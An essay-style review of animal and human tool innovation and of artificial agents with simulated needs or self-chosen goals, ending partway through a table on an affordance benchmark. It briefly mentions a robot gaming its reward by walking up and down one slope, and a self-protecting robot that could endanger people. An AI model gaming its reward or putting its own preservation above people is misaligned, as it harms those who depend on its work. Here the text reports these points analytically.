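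This large difference can't be due to nimbler handling, since the bird only had to choose a hook and tug. Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues think the varied group had learned something more general about how hooks move things. However, random assignment had put all three birds that mastered the ball and stick (Figaro, Fini and Pipin) in the varied group, so perhaps that group was just better at puzzles. The equal results on the seesaw are only weak evidence against this, because the control birds had practised the similar basket task far more. Someone should repeat the experiment with groups matched on an earlier test.

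### Insight or trial and error

Psychologists have argued for a century about what happens just before an animal finds a new use for an object. Edward Thorndike concluded in 1898, from cats that escaped from boxes, that the animal tries things until something works and then repeats it. Köhler thought the animal sometimes grasps how the parts of the situation fit together and then carries out the whole solution. He called this *insight*, and the chimpanzee that turned and grabbed a stick is one of his examples.

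Köhler's most famous chimpanzee, Sultan, had two hollow canes, each too short to reach a banana outside the cage. He tried for over an hour and gave up. Later, while playing with the canes, he happened to hold them in line, pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, and at once ran to the bars to pull in the banana. Köhler saw this as insight. Sultan may well have shown some when he ran to the bars, but he seems to have joined the canes by fiddling with them. Paul Schiller later found that many chimpanzees fit such sticks together when there is no food to reach.

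Experience with sticks also matters a great deal. In 1945 Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees a rake-like stick and food beyond their reach. Only two got the food, and one was already a keen stick user. Birch then let all six play with sticks for three days, without any food to rake in, and afterwards they all solved the problem quickly. An observer who saw only the second test would have attributed their success to insight, without knowing that they had practised with sticks.

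In 2010, Alex Taylor and his colleagues published two experiments that support different conclusions about New Caledonian crows, which make and use stick tools in the wild. In the first experiment, meat hung from a perch on a long string. Many birds solve this problem the first time they see it, by pulling up a loop of string, standing on it and pulling again. This had looked like insight, but each pull also brings the meat visibly closer. When Taylor's team blocked most of the crows' view of the meat, experienced crows became clumsier, and inexperienced ones either failed or succeeded by trial and error. Two inexperienced crows that could watch the meat in a mirror did as well as the experienced ones. So a crow may need only to see that its last pull brought the meat closer.

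In the second experiment, a crow had to pull up a string to get a short stick, use the short stick to get a long one, and use the long one to get the meat. Crows that had practised each step separately completed the whole sequence on their first try. Others that had only ever used strings and sticks to get food directly also managed it. Visible progress explains this result less easily, because the first two steps bring the meat no nearer. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the crows had learned a general rule, that a tool can fetch things that are out of reach, and applied it to getting another tool instead of food.

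*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes a crow called Betty who, the first time she faced a problem with three tools, fetched each one in order and never poked at the food with a tool that was too short. This was only her fourth trial in the study, though she had used tools for years. Betty was already famous for bending a piece of wire into a hook in 2002. Researchers have since seen wild crows bend their tools too, so her bending may have been a routine her species already has. If so, she still applied it to wire, which wild crows don't use, and she used it to make a hook, whereas wild crows bend the handle.

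An elephant called Kandula shows how a sudden solution can build on earlier experience. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* reports that he reached for branches hanging too high for him and ignored the sticks on the ground. A large plastic cube also stood in the yard. In the seventh session he rolled it under the branches and stepped up on it, and after that he did so readily. But he had already stood on the cube once in the first session. Ignoring the sticks also makes sense, because an elephant's trunk is its nose, and holding a stick gets in the way of smelling and feeling for the food. A stick that a monkey could reach with may therefore be nearly useless to an elephant.

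Almost every case that looks like insight involves an animal with relevant experience, and anyone who credits trial and error nearly always has to explain why the animal tried so few useless things. I suspect that the two work together, and that an animal first learns the parts of a solution by trial and error and can then sometimes put them together quickly. The dispute has lasted partly because researchers usually don't know what an animal did before they studied it. Birch's experiment is still a good model because he controlled his animals' earlier experience.

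### Combining things for fun

Sultan's game with the canes fits a recent theory. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, propose that using tools on other objects begins with a tendency to put objects together for no reward. A young crow that likes pushing sticks into holes will eventually push one into a hole with a grub in it. By then it is already good at the action, and it only has to discover that the action can get it food.

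They derive five predictions from this. Species that combine objects more will invent tool use more often, and their combinations will be more complex than those of related species that don't use tools. Both combining and tool use should increase where life is easy. An animal should combine objects before it uses tools, and should start using tools at the age when it combines objects most often. Finally, the kind of combination should match the kind of tool use.

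The best support for the last prediction comes from a study in which Auersperg and other researchers gave parrots and crows cubes, balls, rings and sticks, along with boards full of tubes, holes and poles, but no food. The known tool users combined the objects most. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows put three loose objects together. The crows mostly pushed things into holes and never stacked rings on poles, which suits a bird that probes for grubs with sticks. The cockatoos did both, and their tool use is also more varied. The researchers tested the cockatoos before anyone had seen that group use a tool, which makes it less likely that the birds learned to combine objects by using tools.

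The order is less certain for the crows. Colbourne and Auersperg accept that the crows' ancestors may have used tools first and become fond of combining things as a result. Most of the other evidence is a correlation between species or individuals, and something else, such as a large brain or skilful feet, might produce both the combining and the tool use. Some animals that can use tools but don't do so habitually also support the theory. Japanese macaques and several ordinary crows can learn to use tools in a laboratory after hundreds or thousands of trials, so they have the body and brain for it, but nobody has seen them use tools regularly in the wild.

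The theory leaves out tools that an animal uses on itself, so it doesn't cover Veronika or Bruce. Colbourne and Auersperg think scratching is simpler because the animal only has to keep track of how the tool relates to its own body, and not also of how it relates to something else. That seems a fair reason to treat it separately. Still, NDTV reports that Wiegele remembers Veronika playing with pieces of wood before she scratched herself with them, which is the same order of events.

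The prediction about easy living contradicts the saying that necessity is the mother of invention. Studies of captive apes support the prediction. Wild bonobos hardly ever use tools to get food, while bonobos in zoos and sanctuaries use about as many kinds as chimpanzees do. Wild gorillas rarely use tools either, but a survey of a dozen zoos found that nearly all their gorillas did. But some wild animals use tools more when food is short. On the dry side of one Galápagos island, woodpecker finches catch half their prey with twigs or spines in the dry season. Finches in the lush forest, where insects sit in the open, catch far less of their prey this way. The two findings may be compatible if leisure helps an animal discover a use for an object and hunger then gives it a reason to rely on that use.

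Captivity can also create a need for tools. *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling* identified 17 species of parrot scratching themselves with objects in online videos, bringing the number of known tool-using parrot species to 28. Most wild parrots have companions who preen the places they can't reach. A pet that lives alone doesn't, so it may scratch itself with an object such as a pencil. Captive animals therefore provide good evidence of what a species can do, but little evidence of what it does in the wild or what its tool use evolved for.

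### A box of tacks

By the time people need an object for a new use, they have usually handled it many times and know what it was made for. Karl Duncker, who had worked with Köhler in Berlin, studied how this makes the new use harder to find. In his best-known experiment, published in German in 1935, he asked people to fix three small candles to a door at eye level. They could use the objects on a table, which included tacks, matches and three little cardboard boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them.

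All seven people who were given empty boxes solved the problem. Another seven were given the same boxes with the candles, tacks and matches inside, and only three of them solved it, even though emptying a box takes a second.

Seven people per group is very few. If the contents had made no difference and four of the 14 people were going to fail anyway, there was about a 3.5% chance that all four would be in the full-box group. But the result held up when Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 people in 1952. Within 20 minutes, 24 of the 28 people given empty boxes solved the problem, compared with 12 of the 29 given full boxes.

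Duncker's explanation was that someone who has just seen a box hold tacks thinks of it as a container, and she isn't looking for a container. A simpler explanation is that she may see "a box of tacks" as a single thing and never consider the box separately. Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg found in the 1960s that people did better when a label named the box separately from the tacks, which suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. The two explanations are similar, since in both she fails to think of using the box because it is holding the tacks. But if people fail only because they don't notice the box, we can learn less from the candle problem about their knowledge of what boxes are for than is usually assumed.

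### When children learn what things are for

If knowledge of an object's purpose causes the trouble, people with less of that knowledge should do better. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter tested this in 2000 with children aged five to seven. The children had to help a toy bear reach a high shelf, using building blocks and other small objects. A tower of blocks alone was too short, so they had to turn a box upside down and build on top of it. The blocks and other objects started out inside the box for some children and next to it for others.

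Six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use the box if it had started out full, while five-year-olds took about as long either way. German and Defeyter concluded that younger children aren't yet subject to functional fixedness. In their view, five-year-olds think an object's function is whatever someone wants to do with it, but by six or seven, children think an object is really for the one purpose its maker intended, and seeing the box hold things brings that purpose to mind.

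The "box of tacks" effect doesn't easily explain this, unless older children are somehow more likely to see a box and its contents as one thing. But two age groups differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that ideas about design are responsible. Nor does it show that young children are better inventors, because a child can be free of a wrong idea about an object and still not think of the right one. In 2011 Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a pipe cleaner and a tube with a little bucket at the bottom, a version of the task that made Betty famous. Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook, although even the youngest could do it easily once somebody had shown them.

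In 2005 German and the anthropologist Clark Barrett also looked outside industrial societies for people with less experience of specialised objects. They worked with the Shuar, who live in the Amazon region of Ecuador. At the time, a typical Shuar household had few manufactured goods and used many of them for several jobs. The participants, who were on average 16 years old, did a version of the box problem and another in which they had to bridge a gap with a spoon. Like people elsewhere, they were slower when the object had first appeared in its usual role. This suggests that fixedness does not come from growing up among specialised objects such as can openers and staplers.

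German and Barrett suggested that people everywhere may think of an artefact mainly in terms of what it is designed for. A study of one community can't establish that, and the Shuar make many things with definite purposes, such as blowguns and baskets. The result does show that the effect can occur in people who don't own many gadgets.

### Calling a wick a string

In 2012, the American psychologist Tony McCaffrey published one way to reduce functional fixedness. A person repeatedly asks whether she can break an object into smaller parts and whether her description of each part implies a use. If it does, she replaces the description with one that mentions only shape and material.

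In one of McCaffrey's problems, someone has to fasten two heavy steel rings together using only a long candle, a match and a small steel cube. Most people try to stick the rings together with melted wax, which isn't strong enough. With his method, she would divide the candle into wax and wick, then call the wick a string, because "wick" implies burning. That might remind her that strings tie things. She could then scrape off the wax on the edge of the cube and tie the rings together with the wick.

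People who had learned the method solved 67% more of these problems than people who hadn't, a big improvement for such short training. But McCaffrey's problems all depend on a feature that people tend to overlook, which is what the method is good at finding. Outside the laboratory, a person who has listed an object's features still has to pick out the one that matters for their goal. A candle is also pale, smooth, greasy and lighter than water, and each of its parts has its own list of features.

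### From a goal to a property

Duncker thought that people solve problems by working backwards from the goal to what a solution would have to do. Someone who wants to put candles on a door has to turn that goal into something specific enough to search for, such as a small flat thing that tacks can go through. A cardboard box fits that description, and so does a slice of bark. She knows which of the box's many properties to look for because she worked them out from her goal.

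This helps explain why it matters that the usual method is unavailable. If there were candle holders on the table, she would use them and never consider the boxes. Bruce's neighbours have whole beaks, so they don't need to find another method. Knowing what things are for usually saves this kind of search, because a person who needs to cut string does better to look for scissors than to consider every edge in the room. This knowledge becomes a hindrance only when the right tool is missing. In the candle problem, it draws her attention to the box's current use and away from the fact that it is flat.

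Wanting the goal more doesn't necessarily help. In 1962 Glucksberg offered some people money for solving the candle problem quickly and others nothing. With empty boxes, the money made them slightly faster. With full boxes, those who could win money took about three and a half minutes longer than those who couldn't. An unmet goal can direct attention to the right property, but a strong wish to reach it may make people hold on to the first approach they think of. The cockatoos and the young crows seem to avoid this problem by doing much of their searching before they have a goal.

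People and animals probably get stuck for partly different reasons. The two cockatoos that kept using the central hole had a habit that had always worked, and people have habits like that too. But a six-year-old can get stuck on a box she has never touched, because she knows what boxes are for. No experiment has shown an animal doing that, and it's hard to see how an animal could, since it would need some idea that somebody had made the thing for a purpose.

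Puzzles like these are the best evidence about what keeps people from noticing a use, because the experimenter decides at random who gets the full boxes. They are also easy to give to other kinds of solver, and researchers have since tried them on AI systems. But in a puzzle, someone else has chosen the goal, put everything necessary on the table and implied that there is an answer, whereas nobody told Bruce that anything in the aviary could replace the missing half of his beak.

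## Models and robots with needs or self-chosen goals

Bruce found a new way to preen without anyone setting him the task. Engineers have tried in two ways to build machines that also act without a set task. Some give a simulated body needs, such as a need for water, and let a program learn how to meet them. Others leave out needs and give the program a way to choose its own goals. Either kind of model can show that a proposed mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that animals rely on that mechanism, because a different one might produce the same behaviour.

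### Reward as a fall in drive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer sets a fixed reward for food, such as ten points, whether or not the learner is hungry. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculated the reward from the state of the learner's body. They revived a 1943 argument by the American psychologist Clark Hull that rewards work by reducing bodily needs.

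They describe the body at time *t* as a list of *N* variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each variable $h_{i,t}$ has a set point $h_i^*$. The *drive* is the distance between the body's state $H_t$ and its set points:

$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$

The constants *m* and *n* control how steeply the drive grows. If an action changes the body by $K_t$, its reward is the fall in drive that results:

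$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$

For an animal with only one variable, water, setting *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 makes the drive the square of the deficit. A drink that supplies 3 units and lowers the deficit from 10 to 7 lowers the drive from 100 to 49, so it is worth 51. The same drink is worth only 9 if it lowers the deficit from 3 to 0. If the animal is already at its set point, the drink overshoots it by 3 and is worth −9.

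When there are two variables, a deficit in one makes correcting the other less valuable. Suppose the animal with a water deficit of 10 also has a food deficit of 10. The drink now lowers its drive from √(10⁴ + 10⁴), about 141, to √(7⁴ + 10⁴), about 111, so it is worth 30 instead of 51. Similarly, hunger makes real animals less interested in sex, and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

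Keramati and Gutkin also proved that collecting reward and keeping the body stable amount to the same thing, provided the learner discounts the future, meaning that it counts a later reward for less. Let γ be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. For any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = $D_0 - (1-\gamma)\ \times$ total discounted drive

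where $D_0$ is the drive at the start. Since $D_0$ is fixed, the path with the most reward is the one with the least drive. An animal with a deficit of 3 can drink now for a reward of 9, or one step later for 9γ, which is 8.1 if γ is 0.9. Without discounting, both choices are worth 9 and it has no reason to hurry.

Keramati and Gutkin think this explains why animals prefer rewards sooner. But the result depends on their decision to reward *changes* in drive. If each moment of thirst carried a penalty, waiting would increase the total penalty even for an animal that didn't discount future rewards. So the proof shows that their definition is consistent, but is weak evidence about why real animals are impatient.

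### Where the model fits animals and where it fails

The model accounts well for behaviour that anticipates a need. In an experiment from 1980, rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal could respond to the cue by warming itself or by doing nothing. Unlike a thermostat, which responds only after the temperature falls, it learned to warm itself at the cue, because this kept its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

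The model also explains an odd result with thirsty birds that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter stopped the green key from giving water and gave them a yellow one. Birds that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon pecked it, then slowed down as they filled up. Birds that got the same amount straight into the stomach never learned to peck it. In the model, reward depends on an estimate of the water's effect, based on its taste and feel, while satiety depends on the water the body actually receives. This matches the behavior of hunger neurons in mice, which go quiet at the sight of food but stay quiet only if food reaches the gut.

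The estimate can't come only from the mouth, though. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice unable to taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar water, apparently because of its calories. Keramati and Gutkin set the estimate to zero for anything the animal doesn't taste, so their model would also need to use signals from the gut.

Risk is another mixed case. With a deficit of 10, a certain drink of 3 units is worth 51. An even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth 42 on average, so the model prefers the certain drink. Animals are often cautious in this way. But in 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred the gamble when the safe option wouldn't have covered their energy needs. That makes sense if the safe option means starving, but a drive function of this shape favours the safe option whenever the animal is below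 its set point. (Later experiments on other species have given mixed results.)

The drive is also symmetrical, so an agent that had eaten too much would work to become hungrier. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that a sated animal doesn't do this, and offers a version that penalises only deficits. Neither version fits every variable, since penalising only deficits would ignore overheating, which is as dangerous as being too cold.

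The experiments on rats that lacked salt are harder for the theory to explain. Its simplest version learns the value of each action in each bodily state by trying it, so it can't explain why a lever that had only ever come before disgusting salt water became attractive the first time the rat needed salt. Keramati and Gutkin describe another version, which predicts the coming taste and calculates its value from the body's present state. That version explains why the lever became attractive, but it also implies that rats short of salt would immediately *work* for it, and they didn't until they had tasted it in that state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the dopamine signals that accompany salt appetite. To fit the behaviour as well, the theory probably has to include both versions running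 side by side.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* for very tasty food that applies regardless of need. If a portion supplies *K* units and the drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). For example, a bonus of 6 on a portion of 3 raises it by 1. This describes overeating quite well, but it gives up the idea that all reward comes from reducing drive.

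They acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards tied to a bodily variable. It leaves out company, novelty, and parents that sacrifice themselves for their young, so it doesn't explain the salmon or most play.

Learning by experience is also dangerous when some experiences are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 learners that started 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge. The furthest any learner got from the set point was 61 units, because long runs of steps in one direction are rare in a random walk and each step away taught the learner not to repeat it. Still, if the body failed at 50 units, at least one learner would have died.

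More recent work gives the model more complicated bodies. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that when variables affect one another, the best policy may make one of them worse for a while. A fever, for example, moves body temperature away from its set point but helps clear an infection. The paper also describes simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies simply because the food was somewhere else. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating habits over longer periods.

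### Needs as expectations

*Active inference*, a theory that the British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, describes needs without using rewards. According to the theory, an organism acts to reach the states it "expects" to be in, meaning the states that are probable for its kind of creature. Evolution has kept people's body temperature close to 37°C, so 33°C is improbable for a person. A hiker caught in a snowstorm may correctly predict that she will get that cold, but in the theory's sense she still "expects" 37°C, and she puts on a coat to make that expectation come true.

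The theory measures the improbability of a state by its *surprise*, −ln *p*(*H*). An organism usually can't calculate this directly, so the theory has it minimise a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. Keramati and Gutkin showed how to translate between the two approaches, by assuming that

$p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}$

If the drive is the squared deficit, then a deficit of 1 is about 37% as probable as no deficit, and a deficit of 2 is less than 2% as probable. Surprise works out to drive plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which builds on Keramati and Gutkin's theory, also interprets choosing and learning as ways of reducing surprise.

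The two approaches differ in how the agent gets from a need to an action. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a fall in drive produces a reward, which strengthens the actions that led to it. An agent that never received a reward would learn nothing about what to do. Active inference has no separate reward. The agent uses a model of the world to work out which actions would probably bring about the states it expects. It also gives weight to how much it would learn from each action, so a thirsty agent that doesn't know where to find water has a reason to look around. But engineers can also give a reinforcement learner a bonus for exploring, so the two kinds of agent may behave alike.

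Critics have asked why an organism that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark room and stay there. Friston's answer is that people don't expect to be in dark rooms with nothing to eat, so a hungry person in one is in a very surprising state. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the theory depends on what the organism already expects. Those expectations do the same job as set points, and active inference doesn't remove the question of where they come from.

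### Agents that choose their own goals

An agent driven only by needs has no reason to act once it has met them and foresees no others. Engineers who want a machine to keep learning give it *intrinsic motivation*, a drive to explore or learn that doesn't depend on an outside payoff. One simple method is to reward the machine for seeing things it failed to predict. But such a machine may stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture.

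Another method is to have the machine set itself goals. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, proved that any reward function for a single action can be rewritten in terms of a goal:

$r(c,a) = -\|h(c) - f(a)\|^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$

Here *h*(*c*) is the goal in situation *c*, *f*(*a*) is the outcome of action *a*, and the last two terms account for whatever the distance between goal and outcome doesn't explain. When they rewarded a simulated learner only for visually striking sights, it came to represent objects as things to reach for and to pick out its own hand. This shows how a goal can develop from something that isn't one, and that having a "goal" in this sense is not much of an achievement, since any program with a reward function can have one.

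Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set a higher standard. For them, a goal has two parts: a compact description, such as the position where a block should end up, and a function that measures how close the agent has come. An autotelic agent repeats the following steps:

1. Look at the situation and choose a goal.
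2. Try to reach it, and store what happened.
3. Score the attempt with the goal's own function.
4. Check whether the attempt would have counted as a success for some other goal.
5. Use the scores to improve its skills and its way of choosing goals.

The fourth step lets a robot learn from failures. If it tries to push a block into the corner but the block ends up in the middle of the table, the robot has learned something about how to put blocks there.

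To choose goals, many of these agents use *learning progress*, the change in how often they succeed. Suppose a robot keeps the following record:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cup | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Move the wall | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Guess a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the robot chooses goals in proportion to progress, it will spend about 96% of its attempts on stacking. A rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty would have made it practise the coin toss, where it can't learn anything. Most designers also count a fall in success as progress, so if the robot's success at pushing cups dropped from 96% to 70%, the 26-point change would make it practise pushing them again.

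This rule gives a sensible order for learning skills, but it doesn't describe all play well. A robot that chose activities by learning progress would stop walking round a spiral once it could do so reliably, whereas one of the children walked round it five times.

Most agents called "autotelic" are also less independent than the word implies. Colas and colleagues use it for any agent that selects its own goals, but note that in most systems engineers have defined in advance which goals exist and how to score them. An agent may choose any position for a block, but it can't drop the block from its goals. A few systems learn their own scoring function. One of them, IMAGINE, makes up new goals by recombining words from descriptions of goals it has already met, so it can aim at something it has never seen happen. Colas and colleagues report that this helped it to explore and to apply its skills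 more widely.

### Language models that propose their own tasks

A language model can suggest tasks in plain words, so it depends much less on a list of goals written beforehand. Researchers built several agents on this basis in 2025 and 2026. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes one that can read a user's comments but chooses its own next task. The researchers point out that its implementation and opening instructions still limit what it will choose, even if the instructions are as vague as an order to maximise its long-term creative impact.

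*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a system that invents tasks for itself when it has none waiting. It keeps a catalogue of its skills in categories, and picks new tasks based on how many skills each category contains and how often it has used them. The task list has to cover at least four categories, so that the system doesn't keep practising one thing. It then tries each task in a temporary workspace, writes a report and updates the catalogue. Its designers decided that a broad range of skills was worth having, though the individual tasks may surprise them.

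A model that proposes tasks in words can easily suggest something that the environment doesn't allow. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) warns that tasks proposed in advance may also miss what the agent needs to learn at its present level. It instead lets a model explore first and bases the tasks on what the model finds. In Gibson's terms, the agent has to discover some affordances before it can choose sensible goals. *HERAKLES* (2025) covers a later stage, in which an agent reuses mastered goals as steps towards harder ones. It assumes that something else has already supplied the goals and their reward functions.

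*Is this machine playing?* (2026) starts from much the same complaint as Roli and colleagues, that designers still choose the score, and examines what a capable agent does without a reward, a curriculum or a program that checks its answers. Such an agent's ideas about what is worth doing come largely from human writing. That doesn't make them fake, since children also learn most of their games from other people. But a language model may still choose goals differently from a person, as *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports happened in one learning task.

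### Knowing what is good for the body without acting on it

An agent with a simulated body can learn which actions are good for it and still largely ignore them. Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, trained agents on a 15-by-15 grid. An agent's observations became less noisy towards the right, so it could predict them better. A variable representing its bodily health rose towards the top and fell towards the bottom, but the agent could sense this variable only roughly. It received no reward in the usual sense, and its basic training favoured places where it could predict its observations.

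Each agent also learned to predict how its body would change if it repeated a given action for several steps. Pae calls these predictions a bodily tendency. They affected the agent's choices only if Pae trained a further link, which he calls *conation*, an old word for striving. This link turned the predictions into preferences between actions and pushed the agent's behaviour towards those preferences.

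Pae compared three kinds of agent, with 30 training runs of each. The complete agent had the link and a route by which bodily experience could affect a slowly changing internal record of its history. The second kind had only the link, and the third had only the route. The figures are medians over the last 50 of 180 training episodes. The grid has nine zones, so an agent that wandered evenly would spend 11.1% of its time in each.

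| Condition | Time in the top-right zone | Time in the unfavourable bottom zone |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| No route from body to internal record | 70.1% | 2.2% |
| No link from bodily tendency to action | 38.4% | 14.6% |

The agents without the link predicted the effects on their bodies about as accurately as the others, so they had learned those effects. Their 38.4% is also roughly what one would expect if they ignored their bodies. An agent that stayed on the right to get clear observations, and split its time evenly between top, middle and bottom, would be in the top-right zone a third of the time.

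In a separate test, Pae lowered the agents' bodily variable for 20 steps and then looked for a trace of the drop in their internal record. The trace was large in the complete agent (0.25 on his measure) and in the agent without the link (0.19), but small in the agent without the route (0.04). So the drop could change an agent's internal state even without the link that lets the body guide its actions.

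The experiment shows that a machine can learn what is good for its body without acting on it. The change in behaviour after the link was added is less surprising, because the link trains the agent to prefer actions that help its body. Pae argues that the bodily tendency is not a hidden reward, since the agent learns it from changes in its body and not from a score. But the designer still decided that a rise in the variable should attract the agent. If he had reversed the sign in the link, the same agent would have headed for the bottom. The agent also had help that animals don't get, because the simulation supplied information during training about what each action would have done to its body.

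Pae doesn't claim that the agent has experiences, and says the idea still needs testing in richer worlds and with bodies that have more than one variable. The agent's body had only one, and a fall in it didn't affect how well the agent could see, learn or move.

### Machines that can be damaged

The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) has three needs: thirst, hunger and curiosity. Each need is a number that has a set point and changes with the time since an object last satisfied it. The robot acts on the need furthest from its set point and babbles to communicate that need to a person. This is useful for studying communication, but the robot doesn't drink, and it would not malfunction if its needs went unmet.

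In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist known for his work on emotion, proposed building vulnerable robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a puncture or a strain and act to keep itself intact. They hoped that such a machine would have something equivalent to feelings, which would tell it how well it was doing and help it cope with change. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains this kind of *vulnerability* as a loop, in which the state of the body affects the agent's ability to look after it. A hiker with a twisted ankle, for example, will find it harder to reach help.

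Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the proposal without building a robot. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, which also affected its learning rate, the setting that controls how much the network changes after each example. The digits 5 to 9 raised the rate and 0 to 4 lowered it. Every 100 examples or so, the network could apply or block the current digit's effect. To choose, it simulated itself at both learning rates on recent examples and took the rate that gave better answers.

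Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for example, every 0 was labeled "nine" and every 9 "zero". With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 examples, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable one kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, performed erratically.

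It isn't clear that vulnerability explains the network's success. The successful network was also the only one that checked whether a new learning rate would help before adopting it, which an ordinary program could do without being vulnerable. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with ADAM, a standard method that adjusts learning automatically. Their published pseudocode raises a further doubt, because the effect on the learning rate depends on how the network classifies the digit. If it mistakes a 7 for a 1, its learning rate goes down just as it predicted, so the mistake doesn't expose it to an unexpected effect. A better test would make the effect depend on the true digit, and would include a network that adjusts its learning rate just as carefully but isn't vulnerable.

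Man and colleagues recognise that a robot that protects itself could endanger people. The 2019 proposal addressed this by giving the robot more feelings, so that it could understand those of others. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* explores this in simulation with agents that can sense a partner's internal state as well as their own. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that having a physical body helps an agent to care. But an agent can know that its partner is in trouble without being moved to help, just as Pae's agents could know what was good for their own bodies without acting on it.

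### Did evolution do the same for animals?

Yoshida and colleagues write that homeostatic reinforcement learning doesn't rely on a reward defined outside the agent's body. But in a simulation, the programmer also writes the body. Programmers chose the set points, decided that a deficit of 10 should count for 100, and wrote the rule an autotelic agent uses to choose between goals. One can therefore object that these agents still pursue their designers' goals, though indirectly.

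The usual reply is that animals didn't choose their hunger or thirst either. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the shape of the drive function as adjusted by evolution. Rafiee and Sutton ask that an AI system's standard of success come from the system itself. A mouse's thirst may not meet that requirement either, because it was produced by the successes and failures of the mouse's ancestors.

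This reply counters the argument that an agent can't have its own goals if something else gave it its starting point. Both animals and machines can learn goals from that starting point that nobody foresaw. Their signals can also mislead them. Saccharin tastes like food to a rat but contains no energy. Similarly, a robot that earns points for climbing can collect them by walking up and down one slope.

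In 2010 Satinder Singh and colleagues had a computer search for reward functions, and judged each one by how much food a simulated animal using it ate over its lifetime. In one version, boxes contained food only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward functions rewarded the animal for opening boxes from the start, so it had already learned how by the time food appeared in them. No programmer had decided that opening boxes should be rewarding. The result illustrates how evolution might have made play enjoyable, although Singh and colleagues still chose eating as the measure of success.

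Simulated animals differ from living ones in what their set points are connected to. A programmer can change a simulated animal's preferred temperature from 37 degrees to 20, and the program will run just as well. If a hiker's brain started keeping her body at 20 degrees, she would die. Her enzymes and nerves work near 37 degrees, which limited the set points that could evolve. Similarly, the water that satisfies a mouse's thirst also keeps its cells working, including the cells that make it thirsty, while in most of these models the water only changes a number.

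A robot also differs from a mouse in that it is made to serve someone else's purpose. An engineer who gives a robot a need for charge usually wants it to clean floors, and will replace the battery or the robot if that is cheaper. One could say that genes "use" animals in a similar way, and the salmon shows that selection doesn't always favour the individual, but selection has no purpose of its own that an animal's goals could serve.

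These differences matter less for goals that an agent invents. The child on the spiral got her curiosity from evolution and the robot stacking blocks got its curiosity from an engineer, but neither is worse off for failing. An enactivist can still say that the child, unlike the robot, has a life in which things matter to her. But the spiral matters to her for some reason other than survival, so her need to stay alive doesn't explain what her goal has that the robot's lacks.

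## Tests of AI systems: affordances, improvisation and choice of goals

A vision-language model, an AI system trained on pictures and text together, can identify a tree stump in a photograph as something a person could sit on. It may infer this from the stump's height and flat top, or repeat what people often write about stumps. Either way, the model has no goal of sitting down. Similar doubts arise when researchers test whether AI systems can improvise with objects or choose their own goals, because a good answer may come from human writing and a person usually supplies the goal.

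### Judging what a picture allows

Feng and colleagues found that language models can roughly identify which familiar objects people can sit on or throw, and Bartnik's team found that image networks only partly match people's judgements of where they can walk or swim. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test of 2,000 questions about pictures. Each question has several options, any number of which may be right, and an answer counts only if it includes all the right ones and no others. The questions use "this object" in place of the object's name, so a model has to recognise the object first.

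Some questions are about what an object allows in general, while others depend on circumstances. For example, concrete will bear a person's weight only once it has set, and a pushchair can seat an infant but not an adult.

| Kind of question | Guessing | Best of 17 models | People (worst to best) |
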